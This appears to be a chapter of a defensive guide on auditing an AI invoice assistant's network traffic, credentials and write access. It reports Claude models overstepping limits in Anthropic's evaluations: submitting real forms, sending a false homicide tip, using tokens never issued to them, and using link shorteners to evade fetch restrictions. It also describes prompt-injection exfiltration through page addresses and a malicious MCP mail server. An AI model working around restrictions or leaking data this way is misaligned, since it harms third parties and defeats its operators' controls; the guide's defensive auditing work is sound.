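Much of the traffic in the 2025 study resulted from what the user had asked for. An assistant that summarises pages on its maker's server has to send the page there. Merlin also sent what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on the US tax authority's refund page, and it sent users' questions to Google Analytics. Under this section's categories, sending the form entries was excessive and sending the questions to Google Analytics was a leak, unless the user had agreed to it.

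A browser extension can summarise a page without sending the page's contents. Perplexity's extension sent the address and let its server fetch the page, so the server couldn't see pages behind the user's login. An auditor can sometimes support a claim that a transfer is excessive by pointing to a competitor that works without it.

The 2026 audits found that some data for analytics services travels through the chatbot's own domain. Jazlan and colleagues found fields belonging to Datadog and Statsig in requests to `chatgpt.com`, and Microsoft Copilot sent Clarity's traffic through `copilot.microsoft.com`. A destination check would pass these requests, so the auditor also has to read the fields in requests to approved hosts.

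Leaks can also occur after the first answer. Bekos and colleagues took nine chatbots that had leaked titles or prompts and tested one action at a time. Six leaked when the user submitted a prompt, but all nine leaked when the user opened an older conversation. A capture that stopped after the first answer would have missed three of them. For the invoice assistant, this means recording what happens when the clerk reopens an earlier conversation, deletes one or changes a setting.

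The researchers also used their modified browser to find out why so many sites leaked page titles. The analytics scripts read the title, as they would on any website, but chatbots put a summary of the user's question in it. Network traffic alone would show the title leaving but not which script read it or how.

These audits describe each product at one moment. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers in question during the study by Bekos and colleagues, and TheLawGPT fixed its leak after they reported it. They tested from a single US location and accepted every request to allow tracking. The search methods also apply to an agent that calls tools from a company's own machine, but the percentages don't, because such an agent may load no advertising scripts.

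### Detecting attacks in tool calls

Reading every request by hand becomes impractical once an agent is in daily use. One alternative is to train a classifier on past sessions. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested this on records of tool calls and replies, like those an MCP wrapper keeps. The classifiers judged each session after it had ended, so they could help a reviewer but not block a request.

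Zavrak compared two kinds of input. The metadata consisted of each tool's name, a number computed from its arguments and the length of its reply. The content consisted of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the arguments and replies. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones across 80 tasks. In the attacked sessions, somebody had changed the tools' inputs, outputs or both.

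Zavrak's results depended heavily on how the data was divided. With a random split, sessions from the same task can end up in both the training set and the test set. A classifier can then appear to recognise attacks by learning which tools go with which task. In the stricter test, no task appeared in both sets. The scores below are AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random attacked session above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

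| Input | Random split | Split by task |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Under the stricter test, metadata was only a little better than guessing. Both rows show results from the same type of neural network. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, did better on content, reaching 0.975 with the split by task. A company buying a detector should therefore ask whether the maker tested it on tasks that weren't in its training data.

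The 0.975 score needs qualification. At its default setting, XGBoost caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of normal ones. On a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, no method scored above 0.784. All the attacked sessions in the main dataset came from one model, while the normal ones came from eight, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize that model's style.

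One of the neural networks caught 86.9% of attacks that changed both inputs and outputs, but only 36.8% of those that changed inputs alone. The second figure is rough because the test had just 57 sessions of that kind. A plausible reason for the low rate is that one altered argument barely changes the meaning of a call. This was the weakest result, and it matters most for leaks like the one to Harrow Paper's site, which needed only one added value in an address.

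### Pipelock, an automatic scanner

Other tools use fixed rules. *Pipelock* is an open-source scanner by Joshua Waldrep that sits between an agent and the network. According to Help Net Security's *Pipelock*, the agent holds the secrets but has no direct network access, while the scanner has network access but no secrets. Every request must pass through the scanner if the operator has blocked all other routes to the network, as in the Docker arrangement described earlier.

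The scanner runs each request through 11 checks, including blocked domains, limits on how much data each domain may receive, and 48 patterns for credentials such as access keys and account numbers. It decodes base64, hexadecimal and URL encoding before looking for these patterns. It also checks replies against 25 patterns typical of prompt injection. If it can't read something, for example because the body is too large or in an unknown compressed format, it blocks the request.

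Waldrep told Help Net Security that most agent-security tools, which compete with his own, need the agent's cooperation, and that an agent under an attacker's influence can skip them. The counts of checks and patterns describe what Pipelock looks for, but the article gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Pipelock's description on Glama, a directory of MCP software, mentions a public set of test attacks, which a buyer could run before relying on the program.

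According to the same description, Pipelock can read encrypted requests only when TLS interception is on. Otherwise it checks little more than the host name. An auditor should send a request containing a fake key through Pipelock over an encrypted connection and confirm that Pipelock flags or blocks it.

On the ten-line capture, Pipelock might stop the transfer to `metrics.example` if it couldn't read the body. It would probably allow the leak to Harrow Paper's site. It would decode `ref`, but `HP7Q4M2XK9` looks like an invoice reference rather than a credential. It might instead catch the hidden text on the contact page if the wording matched one of its patterns.

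### The arithmetic of false alarms

Leaks are rare in most captures, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a capture has 10,000 requests and two of them are leaks. A detector catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. On average it gives:

- 0.90 × 2 = 1.8 true alarms
- 0.01 × 9,998 ≈ 100 false alarms

About one alarm in 57 is real. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need eight and a half hours to go through them all. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests, it would raise about 10 false alarms, one alarm in seven would be real, and the review would take an hour.

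A capture can easily reach ten thousand requests. The general-purpose chatbot sites in the study by Bekos and colleagues averaged 540 outgoing requests per prompt, so 19 prompts would be enough. The invoice assistant sends far fewer, but an office that uses it all day would reach ten thousand within weeks.

The same arithmetic applies to Zavrak's classifiers. At XGBoost's error rates, if one session in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 78 would be real.

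When a company chooses or adjusts a detector, the false-alarm rate therefore deserves more attention than the catch rate. In this example, raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would find 0.18 more leaks on average, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would spare the reviewer 90 false alarms. A reviewer who has dismissed 50 alarms in a row is also likely to spend less than five minutes on the next one.

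Reviewers can reduce the load further by starting with the most reliable signals. A ten-character canary string of random capitals and digits has about 3.7 quadrillion possible values, so it will almost never appear by chance. Every canary match outside its permitted destinations and every unlisted host deserves a person's attention. Reviewers can check alarms from patterns and classifiers afterward.

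False alarms also tend to repeat. If 80 of the 100 come from the same harmless status report, the reviewer can examine a few, write a narrow rule for that host, method and set of fields, and dismiss the rest together. The rule shouldn't exempt the whole host, because that would also exempt a leak like the one to Harrow Paper's site.

The requests that raised no alarm also need some checking. If the detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each leak, it will miss at least one of the two about 19% of the time. Reading 100 requests at random would have only about a 2% chance of including either leak. Reading one request from each group that shares a host, a method and a set of field names works better, because a leak often adds a field that normal requests don't have. The request with `ref` would be in its own group.

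## Starting with read-only access and making it hold

A capture shows a harmful request only after the receiving service has acted on it, so at first the company lets the invoice assistant look things up but not change anything. People use "read-only" to mean four different things, so how well this works depends on who enforces the limit.

### Four things called read-only

The table starts with the strongest.

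| Kind | Example for the invoice assistant | Who refuses a write | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted credential or database role | A token that can read payments but not edit them | The accounting service or the database | The token allows more than its name suggests, or the agent finds another one |
| Network rule | A proxy that passes only retrieval requests | The auditor's proxy | A service makes a change in response to a retrieval request |
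| Tool label | `readOnlyHint: true` on `get_payments` | The harness, if it acts on the label | The tool's author made a mistake or lied |
| Instruction to the model | "Only look things up" in the system prompt | Nobody but the model itself | The model misreads it, or follows an injected instruction instead |

The credential comes first because the accounting service can identify what each request would do. It can reject a change to a vendor's bank details whichever tool sent the request, even if an attacker's text is steering the model. But restricting the credential works only where the company has an account. A contact form on a vendor's website accepts entries from anybody, so there is no credential to restrict, and the company also needs the network rule to stop the agent from submitting the form.

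An instruction is still worth writing, since a model that follows it will cause fewer problems, but it shouldn't count as a control. In the Silent Egress tests, the agent tried to send the secret in two runs out of three even with a warning in the system prompt.

### What a tool's label is worth

MCP's developers argued about this when they introduced the labels. According to Model Context Protocol's post on the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a harness could use a flag that it can't trust, and Basil Hosmer wanted harnesses to ignore all labels from untrusted servers. The developers compromised by letting each harness decide how much weight to give a label. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for its C# software kit, however, tells harnesses never to base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers.

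According to Model Context Protocol, most harnesses treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it. Some then skip the confirmation step for tools labelled read-only. In those harnesses, a server that falsely labels a tool read-only can get it run without the user seeing the call first. The auditor can avoid this by keeping confirmation on for third-party tools, whatever their labels.

Even an accurate read-only label doesn't rule out data leaks. `readOnlyHint` describes whether a tool modifies its environment, and a separate label, `openWorldHint`, describes whether it deals with outside parties. `fetch_page` could accurately have both labels and still send payment data to a stranger by including it in a page address.

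To test a label, the auditor can export all the test company's records, call the tool repeatedly with varied arguments, export the records again and compare the two files. A new record or a changed amount means the label is wrong, though a changed "last viewed" date is probably harmless. The comparison covers only the accounting service, so the auditor also needs the capture to see whether the tool changed something elsewhere.

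Some servers offer their own read-only mode, which can be more useful than labels if it removes the tools that can write. Model Context Protocol reports that about 17% of users had turned on GitHub's read-only mode by March 2026. A company that installs someone else's server still has to test this mode, because the server's own code enforces it.

### Restricted credentials and database roles

For the invoice assistant, the auditor creates an accounting-service token that can only read the test company's vendors and payments. Services define permissions differently, so a permission called "read" might cover every company on the account or include the right to export the whole ledger. The auditor should read the permission's definition and then try requests just outside it.

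The token should also expire soon. In a setup Cloudflare describes, the agent holds a token that only proves its identity and exchanges it for a very short-lived access token. The company can cancel the identity token when the job ends. Many services don't support this. For those, the auditor can issue an ordinary token for the test and revoke it afterwards.

If the company kept its ledger in its own database, it would use a restricted role instead. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, that could look like this:

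```sql
CREATE ROLE invoice_reader LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA accounts TO invoice_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON accounts.vendors, accounts.payments TO invoice_reader;
```

`SELECT` allows the role to read those two tables. The role can't update them or read the payroll table, because nobody has granted it those rights. But a `SELECT` query can call functions stored in the database, and some functions run with their owner's rights, so a query that looks read-only may change data. The auditor should list the functions the role can run and revoke its permission to run any that change data.

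Some services offer only full-access keys. For these, Cloudflare suggests writing the missing permissions into a proxy, which moves enforcement from the service to the network.

### The network rule and "safe" methods

RFC 9110, the current HTTP standard, calls some request methods safe, meaning that "the client does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* lists GET, HEAD and OPTIONS as common examples. HEAD retrieves a page's headers without its contents, and OPTIONS checks what the server supports.

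The definition covers what the client requests, but the server's code determines what happens. MDN notes that a server may log a GET or count it in its statistics. If the accounting service charges for each lookup, an agent stuck in a loop can run up a bill using only GETs.

Some GET requests have worse effects. RFC 9110 gives the example of web-editing software that deletes a page when somebody opens an address such as `page?do=delete`. The standard requires the site's owner to disable such actions for safe methods such as GET, but the owner may not have done so. E-mail links that unsubscribe a reader or approve a request often work the same way. An agent with read-only access that sends only GET requests could therefore approve a payment by opening every link in a message.

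Still, most services follow the convention closely enough for a rule based on methods to be useful. In a short example Cloudflare gives for its sandboxes, a function on the host machine receives every HTTP request that leaves the sandbox. The function forwards GET requests. For any other method, it logs the method and address and returns status 405, "Method Not Allowed", so the request never reaches its destination.

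Suppose the auditor applied this rule unchanged to the invoice assistant. The harness would try to send the clerk's question to the model provider in a POST, the proxy would refuse it, and the test would be over. The directory also uses POST for searches. A workable rule therefore needs a few exceptions, each limited to one host and path. As an add-on for mitmproxy, it could look like this:

```python
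import logging
from mitmproxy import http

HOSTS = {"model.example", "directory.example",
         "accounting.example", "harrow-paper.example"}
POSTS = {("model.example", "/v1/messages"),
         ("directory.example", "/search")}

def refuse(flow):
    r = flow.request
    logging.warning("refused %s %s", r.method, r.pretty_url)
    flow.response = http.Response.make(405, b"Lookups only")

def http_connect(flow):
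    if flow.request.host not in HOSTS:
        refuse(flow)

def request(flow):
    r = flow.request
    plain_get = (r.method == "GET" and not r.raw_content
                 and "upgrade" not in r.headers)
    listed_post = r.method == "POST" and (r.host, r.path) in POSTS
    if r.host not in HOSTS or not (plain_get or listed_post):
        refuse(flow)
```

The `http_connect` function refuses unlisted hosts before the proxy looks up their names or contacts them. The `request` function then checks each decrypted request. It refuses a GET that has a body, because a GET doesn't need one and a program could use it to send a file out. It also refuses a GET with an `Upgrade` header. WebSocket connections usually begin with such a request, and the messages that follow have no methods for the proxy to check.

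The exceptions can still let writes through. A POST to the model provider could trigger a tool that runs on the provider's machines and writes to an outside service, so provider-run tools have to stay off. The rule also can't separate reads from writes on a remote MCP server, because both arrive as POSTs to the same address. The proxy would have to check the tool name in each request to such a server.

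A strict rule can also block harmless requests. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* lists QUERY, a method recently standardized in RFC 10008, which retrieves data but sends the search terms in the request body. If the directory switched to QUERY, the add-on would block searches until the auditor added an exception. This would be a minor problem, and the log would show the cause immediately.

The capture also keeps the full contents of each refused request, so the auditor can see what the agent tried to send. These attempts are useful evidence when the company later considers allowing writes.

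### What read-only access leaves exposed

Read-only access protects the accounting records from changes but doesn't keep them secret, as the leak to Harrow Paper's site showed. That request carried one invoice reference, but a page address can hold much more. RFC 9110 recommends that programs support addresses of at least 8,000 bytes. A payment record with a vendor's name, amount, date and invoice number takes about 60 bytes, so one GET request could carry about 130 payments. The 4 KB limit on the expected-traffic list would reduce that to perhaps 50 after the headers, but the agent could send more than one request.

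Such theft is possible when an agent can read private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can communicate with the outside, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The invoice assistant can read the ledger, reads vendors' web pages, and can contact outside servers through `fetch_page`, none of which requires write access.

Model Context Protocol concludes that risk depends on the combination of tools in a session and can't be judged from a single tool. An agent with only `get_payments` and the accounting service has no obvious way to leak data, but adding `fetch_page` from a different server gives it one. A tool that runs shell commands is even more dangerous. A command can read files, change them and connect to other machines, so an assistant with unrestricted shell access isn't read-only in any useful sense.

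The company can prevent this combination by separating the tools. Once the agent has read payment records, the harness could refuse page fetches for the rest of the session. In the ten-request capture described earlier, the agent read the ledger before it fetched Harrow Paper's contact page, so this rule would have blocked the fetch and prevented the leak that followed. The clerk would have to ask for the payment date and the contact address in separate sessions. That seems acceptable for an accounts office, but the rule would make a research assistant that constantly moves between private notes and the web nearly useless.

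The fresh session also has to start with nothing from the earlier conversation. If the harness copies in a summary of that conversation, the payment data comes back too.

### Letting the agent open only supplied addresses

A less restrictive approach lets the agent fetch pages but not compose their addresses. Anthropic took this approach with its API's web fetch tool, which Willison (2025) described at its release in *Claude API*. The tool could open only addresses that had already appeared in a user's message, in the result of a tool that the harness ran, or in an earlier search or fetch.

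The harness or provider enforces this by comparing text, so it doesn't matter how persuasive an injected instruction is. This check would have stopped the leak to Harrow Paper's site, because the model had added the invoice reference to the address, and the complete address had never appeared in the conversation.

Willison thought this refusal was the most protective part of the design but saw a weakness in the list of accepted sources. Many programs paste outside text, such as an e-mail, into what the model receives as the user's message, so every address in that e-mail counts as one the user supplied. Anthropic warned that some risk remained and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Willison (2026) writes in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that in July 2026 a researcher reported a gap in the rule,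 which Anthropic has since closed.

The tool also accepts a list of permitted domains, which Willison considers a much stronger protection if none of the listed domains can pass data on. He adds that such domains are hard to choose. The company had good reason to list Harrow Paper's site, for example, but the data leaked there. The two rules work better together, since the list limits where a request can go and the other rule limits what its address can contain.

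An auditor shouldn't assume that other fetch tools follow the same rule. For the invoice assistant's own `fetch_page`, the harness could keep a list of addresses that the clerk typed or the directory returned, and open only exact matches. Addresses found on vendors' pages should stay off that list. This will block some ordinary browsing, such as following a link from a vendor's home page to its contact page, so the auditor may have to add a few known pages by hand.

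### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) shows what can happen when instructions are the main barrier. In its four groups of cases, Claude models ran commands on someone else's server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a fetch tool.

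Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*). Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, according to Search Engine Journal.

The submitted forms are the closest parallel to the invoice assistant. In one evaluation, a research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, it submitted the real form instead. In another, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but the model submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. It apparently understood the instruction but was wrong about the website, so a better-worded prompt might not have prevented the submissions.

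Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. On 18 July, it was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a tip form. It wrote that it remembered seeing somebody who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

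The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay unacceptable. Most such forms use POST, so a rule that logged and refused every unlisted POST request would probably have stopped the tip and recorded the attempt at once.

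A different weakness is that a rule against writes might have let through the cases of restricted data, because they were attempts to read. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens that a local government's map page sends to every visitor's browser and used them to query the map's server directly. In another, it used a similar token to query a state agency's database without paying the fee. A restricted credential wouldn't have helped either, because nobody had issued these tokens to the model. The credential column of the expected-traffic list would have exposed their use, and an allowlist might have blocked the direct queries if it named only the host of the public page.

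Some actions are hard to classify as reads or writes. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* describes a case in which Mythos 5 accepted a website's data-use agreement on its own to reach the data behind it. The goal was only to retrieve data, but accepting terms can bind the person or company the model works for. Creating a short link also leaves a record on a third party's server, and some link shorteners create the link in response to a GET request. For an audit, both actions should count as writes.

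Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed in July and September. The cases are good evidence that these failures occur, but the report gives no basis for estimating how common they are. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic investigated itself and didn't publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic also acknowledges, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that the review was unfinished and that an earlier search had missed some transcripts.

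Anthropic responded with technical limits. It has cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. It also dropped some public evaluations, took others offline, restricted Claude's internet tools and began to fix or remove training tasks that encourage workarounds. According to Search Engine Journal, the new safeguards blocked every reported case when Anthropic tested them. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show how well the safeguards would handle unfamiliar ones. The report announced no change to web access in customers' products, so a company that uses Claude should set its own limits.

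### A checklist for the invoice assistant

| Setting | How the auditor confirms it |
|---|---|
| E-mail, shell access and provider-run tools are off | The tool definitions in the captured requests to the model don't include them |
| The accounting token can read only the test company's vendors and payments | Direct requests for other records, and direct writes, fail |
| The agent's environment holds no other working credential | A search of its files and environment variables finds none |
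| The proxy refuses unlisted hosts, methods and paths | One planted request of each kind fails and appears in the log |
| `fetch_page` opens only supplied addresses | It refuses a working address on Harrow Paper's site that hasn't appeared in the conversation |
| Page fetches stop after a payment lookup | A fetch that worked before the lookup fails after it |
| The agent stops when it can't finish | The auditor gives it impossible tasks and reads the capture |

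For the last row, the auditor could ask for an invoice that the token can't read, or send the agent to a vendor page that always returns an error. In a good run, the agent stops and reports the problem. If the capture instead shows it trying other addresses, looking for another token or filling in the vendor's contact form, the auditor has found persistence in a setting where it does no harm. A few runs without this behaviour don't rule it out. According to ITmedia, Anthropic repeats its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour.

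The proxy's refusals can prompt the agent to try a workaround, because a 405 error looks like one more obstacle. The auditor could change the reply to explain that the test permits only lookups and that the agent should stop and report. This may reduce retries, but it is another instruction the agent may ignore, so the proxy still has to refuse any further forbidden requests.

### Testing that a write fails

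The auditor should test the token and the proxy separately, since either could hide a fault in the other. While the agent isn't running, the auditor tries to change the memo on a spare invoice, number 9001. This requires a second token with write access to the test company. The auditor keeps that token away from the agent and revokes it after the test.

```bash
try_write() {
  curl -i -X PATCH https://accounting.example/invoices/9001 \
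    -H "Authorization: Bearer $1" \
    -H "Content-Type: application/json" \
    -d "{\"memo\": \"$2\"}"
}

# Outside the container: must succeed
try_write "$WRITE_TOKEN" WRITETEST1

# Outside the container: the accounting service must refuse
try_write "$AGENT_TOKEN" WRITETEST2

# Inside the container: the proxy must refuse
try_write "$WRITE_TOKEN" WRITETEST3
```

The first attempt shows that the request is correct and the service is working. The second bypasses the proxy, so only the agent's token can stop it. The third uses a token that can write, so only the proxy can stop it.

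Before the second attempt, the auditor should use the agent's token to read invoice 9001. If the read fails, the token may have expired, and a refused write would prove nothing. After the third attempt, the reply should contain the proxy's own text, "Lookups only", and the accounting service's log should show no request from the container.

The auditor then opens invoice 9001 on the service's website. The memo should still be `WRITETEST1`. If it has changed to `WRITETEST2`, the agent's token can write, whatever status code the service returned. If it has changed to `WRITETEST3`, the request got past the proxy.

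A service may block edits but still allow new records, so the auditor repeats the test for creating a vendor, deleting a payment and every other kind of write listed in the service's documentation. The auditor should rerun the tests whenever somebody renews the token or changes the proxy's rules.

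## Widening access from reading to writing

Once tests show that writes fail, the company can decide which ones to allow. Suppose the accounts office wants the invoice assistant to answer vendors' payment questions by e-mail and add memos to invoices. The assistant could gain this access in four stages.

### The stages for the invoice assistant

| Stage | Evidence required to enter | What the auditor monitors | What sends the agent back |
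|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The set-up checks pass and every test write fails | Destinations, fields, canary strings, refused requests | A leak, an attempted write, or a search for another credential |
| Draft without sending | 300 varied lookups without a failure | The recipient, facts and data in each draft | A wrong recipient, another vendor's data, or an attempt to send |
| Write with approval of each action | 300 drafts without a serious error; a decrypted test message that matches its tool call; a clerk who catches planted errors | Each approved message against the one that went out; the clerk's rejections | A message that went out unapproved or altered; planted errors that the clerk missed |
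| Write alone within limits | 300 to 3,000 approved writes without a serious error, depending on the possible harm; limits that hold in direct tests | Every recipient and total; a random sample of messages in full | A serious error, or any write outside the limits |

A failure normally sends the agent back one stage, but a leak sends it back to invented records. Before the first run, the auditor decides what counts as a failure, because it is tempting to excuse a borderline case at run 280. For drafts, failures would include wrong amounts but not clumsy sentences.

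At the drafting stage, the harness should save each draft outside the mail account, because a mail service may not separate permission to create drafts from permission to send them. The draft should be a plain-text file because a formatted draft can contain an image whose web address includes payment data. The clerk's mail program might request that address, and so send out the data, as soon as the clerk opens the draft.

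At the approval stage, the harness must show the clerk the whole message and then send exactly that message, so that the model can't revise it after the clerk approves it. Silverlock recommends fixing the complete request, including its recipient and arguments, before checking it, then executing the same version.

### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent fails at a rate ε and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

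(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so ε ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is about 2.996. The exact formula gives these bounds:

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that ten successes in a row don't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. That figure is an upper bound, not a best guess. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of a failure on the eleventh run would be 1 in 12, or about 8%.

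A system with a low failure rate can also pass a test without failing once. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a system that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 73.1% chance of completing a 313-prompt test without a failure.

Even a low failure rate adds up once nobody checks each action. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that 1,000 unattended actions with a 0.5% failure rate would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. If the invoice assistant sent 20 e-mails a day and failed 1% of the time, it would send a bad one about once a week.

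At 20 e-mails a day, the office would need 15 working days for 300 messages and 150 for 3,000. Test runs are faster, but someone still has to judge the drafts, and 3,000 drafts at a minute each would take 50 hours. An update to the model or a tool may well arrive before the count is complete. A small company can therefore use counting to rule out frequent failures, but can rarely use it to prove that failures are very uncommon. Setting limits that reduce the damage from a single failure makes more sense.

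There are several ways to get the count wrong:

- The runs may not be independent. Asking about invoice 4417 300 times tests almost nothing beyond invoice 4417. The runs need different vendors, amounts and wording, in roughly the mix the office sees.
- The auditor may restart after each failure without fixing anything. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 299 runs in a row, so with enough attempts it will eventually pass. If nothing has changed, the earlier runs still count, and an agent with one failure needs about 473 runs in total to support the 1% bound.
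- Human review may hide failures. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that approved runs measure the failure rate under review, whereas the company needs to know the rate without it. The auditor should score what the agent proposed before the clerk corrected it, and count a draft rejected for a serious error as a failure.

The bound also doesn't cover deliberate attacks. An attacker chooses the text most likely to work and can reuse it, so the failure rate on ordinary invoices is a poor predictor of the rate on malicious ones. The auditor should test prompt injection separately and report those results on their own.

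### What restarts the count

Three hundred clean lookups include no e-mails, so they provide little evidence of how often the agent would send one to the wrong person. They also don't test whether it would send a message twice, confuse two vendors with similar names, or promise payment on a date it made up. The lookups do show whether the agent leaked data or tried forbidden writes. Either is a good reason to withhold write access, but the absence of both isn't enough to justify granting it.

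The drafting stage fills much of this gap because the auditor can check recipients and amounts before anything goes out. Drafting doesn't test the send tool itself, which might retry after a timeout and deliver a message twice, so the approval stage needs its own count.

The count also restarts when the model, the tool version, the task or the agent's standing instructions change, because the formula assumes that every run has the same chance of failure. Even a switch from payment confirmations to overdue reminders makes a new kind of error possible, such as sending a reminder about an invoice that the vendor has already paid.

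An agent can change without any action by the company, for example when the provider points a general model name to a newer version. The auditor should therefore request a version that won't change, where one exists, and check the model name in the captured replies. After such a change, the old test cases are still useful for comparison, but their old results came from an agent that the company no longer runs.

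### The postmark-mcp case

In September 2025, the e-mail tool server `postmark-mcp` showed how an update can invalidate a clean record. The server was on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and let AI assistants send e-mail through the Postmark delivery service. The security company Koi first disclosed the case, in a report that Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates to 25 September.

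According to Koi, versions 1.0.0 through 1.0.15 worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put an outside address in the BCC field of every message, so the developer received a hidden copy. Koi's software flagged the change in behaviour, and its researchers then found the line. When Koi contacted the developer, he didn't reply but removed the package from npm. Installations already on users' machines kept working and kept sending him copies of messages.

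Postmark said the package was an impersonation and denied any involvement. Koi says the developer copied the code from Postmark's public project and published it under the same name. Checking the publisher would therefore have revealed a good reason to reject the package before any test.

Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious, but this package's good record was probably much shorter. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded it on 15 September and released the bad version on 17 September. By those dates, the fifteen good versions covered about two days, so the number of versions is weak evidence of how long anyone had used them.

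The scale is uncertain too. Koi took 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 e-mails a day. Koi presents these figures as guesswork. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, and one organisation may download a package many times.

As with the hidden recipient described earlier, the tool messages and connection sizes would have looked normal. An auditor would have needed the decrypted request or the mail service's delivery log to find the copy. A clerk approving the call would also have missed it, because the server added the extra address after the approval.

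### Pinning versions and repeating the audit

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) notes that users who automatically ran the latest version, a common practice, began leaking e-mail without knowing it. The company should instead pin each tool server to the version it audited. For a server started with `npx`, which downloads and runs npm packages, the harness's configuration might contain:

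```json
"mail": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "example-mail-mcp@1.0.15"]
}
```

Without `@1.0.15`, `npx` may fetch a newer version. Even with it, the package may load newer versions of its dependencies. A stronger method is to install everything once in a container image, audit that image and run the same image every day. The package registry can then stay off the allowlist.

The company can confirm that the code hasn't changed by comparing its hash with the one recorded during the audit. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) recommends that MCP harnesses check a tool's code or definition this way. According to *MCP-38* (2026), current harnesses don't warn users when a tool's definition changes, so the auditor has to compare the saved `tools/list` replies. But a server can change its code while keeping the same definition, and hashing the definition alone won't detect that.

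A remote tool server is harder to control because its operator can change the code at any time. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that MCP has no version pinning for tool descriptions, and a server audited on one day may behave differently on another. For e-mail, a local server is safer if the proxy can read its outgoing requests. If the company must use a remote server, the auditor should repeat the canary tests on a schedule, though the tests may still miss what happens on the operator's machines.

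Pinning also keeps old security flaws in place. *MCPThreatHive* mentions a flaw in `mcp-remote`, a widely used connection program, that let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine. The company therefore needs to check regularly for security updates and audit each one before installing it:

1. Compare the new code and tool definitions with the old ones.
2. Install the update in the test environment and repeat the planted requests and the tests in which a write must fail.
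3. Send the same ten messages through both versions and compare the decrypted requests field by field.
4. If nothing unexpected appears, run the new version with approval and start a new count.

With `postmark-mcp`, the third step would have exposed the new BCC field on the first message. A more careful attacker could wait a week before copying anything, so the auditor has to keep comparing recipients during daily use.

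### Earned permissions or limits on each task

A company still needs a rule for promoting and demoting the agent. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* bases permissions on a score from 0 to 100, calculated over the agent's last 50 actions:

| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
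| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify; people review anomalies |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with checks only afterwards |

The score combines accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each), and efficiency (15%). Every agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must keep its score more than five points above the bottom of the new tier for the whole 50-action window. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a separate minimum or the system detects an injection.

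The separate safety minimum is essential because an agent that scored 50 for safety and 100 for everything else would have an overall score of 90, enough for the trusted tier. AWS doesn't give a value for the minimum, so a company copying the design must choose one.

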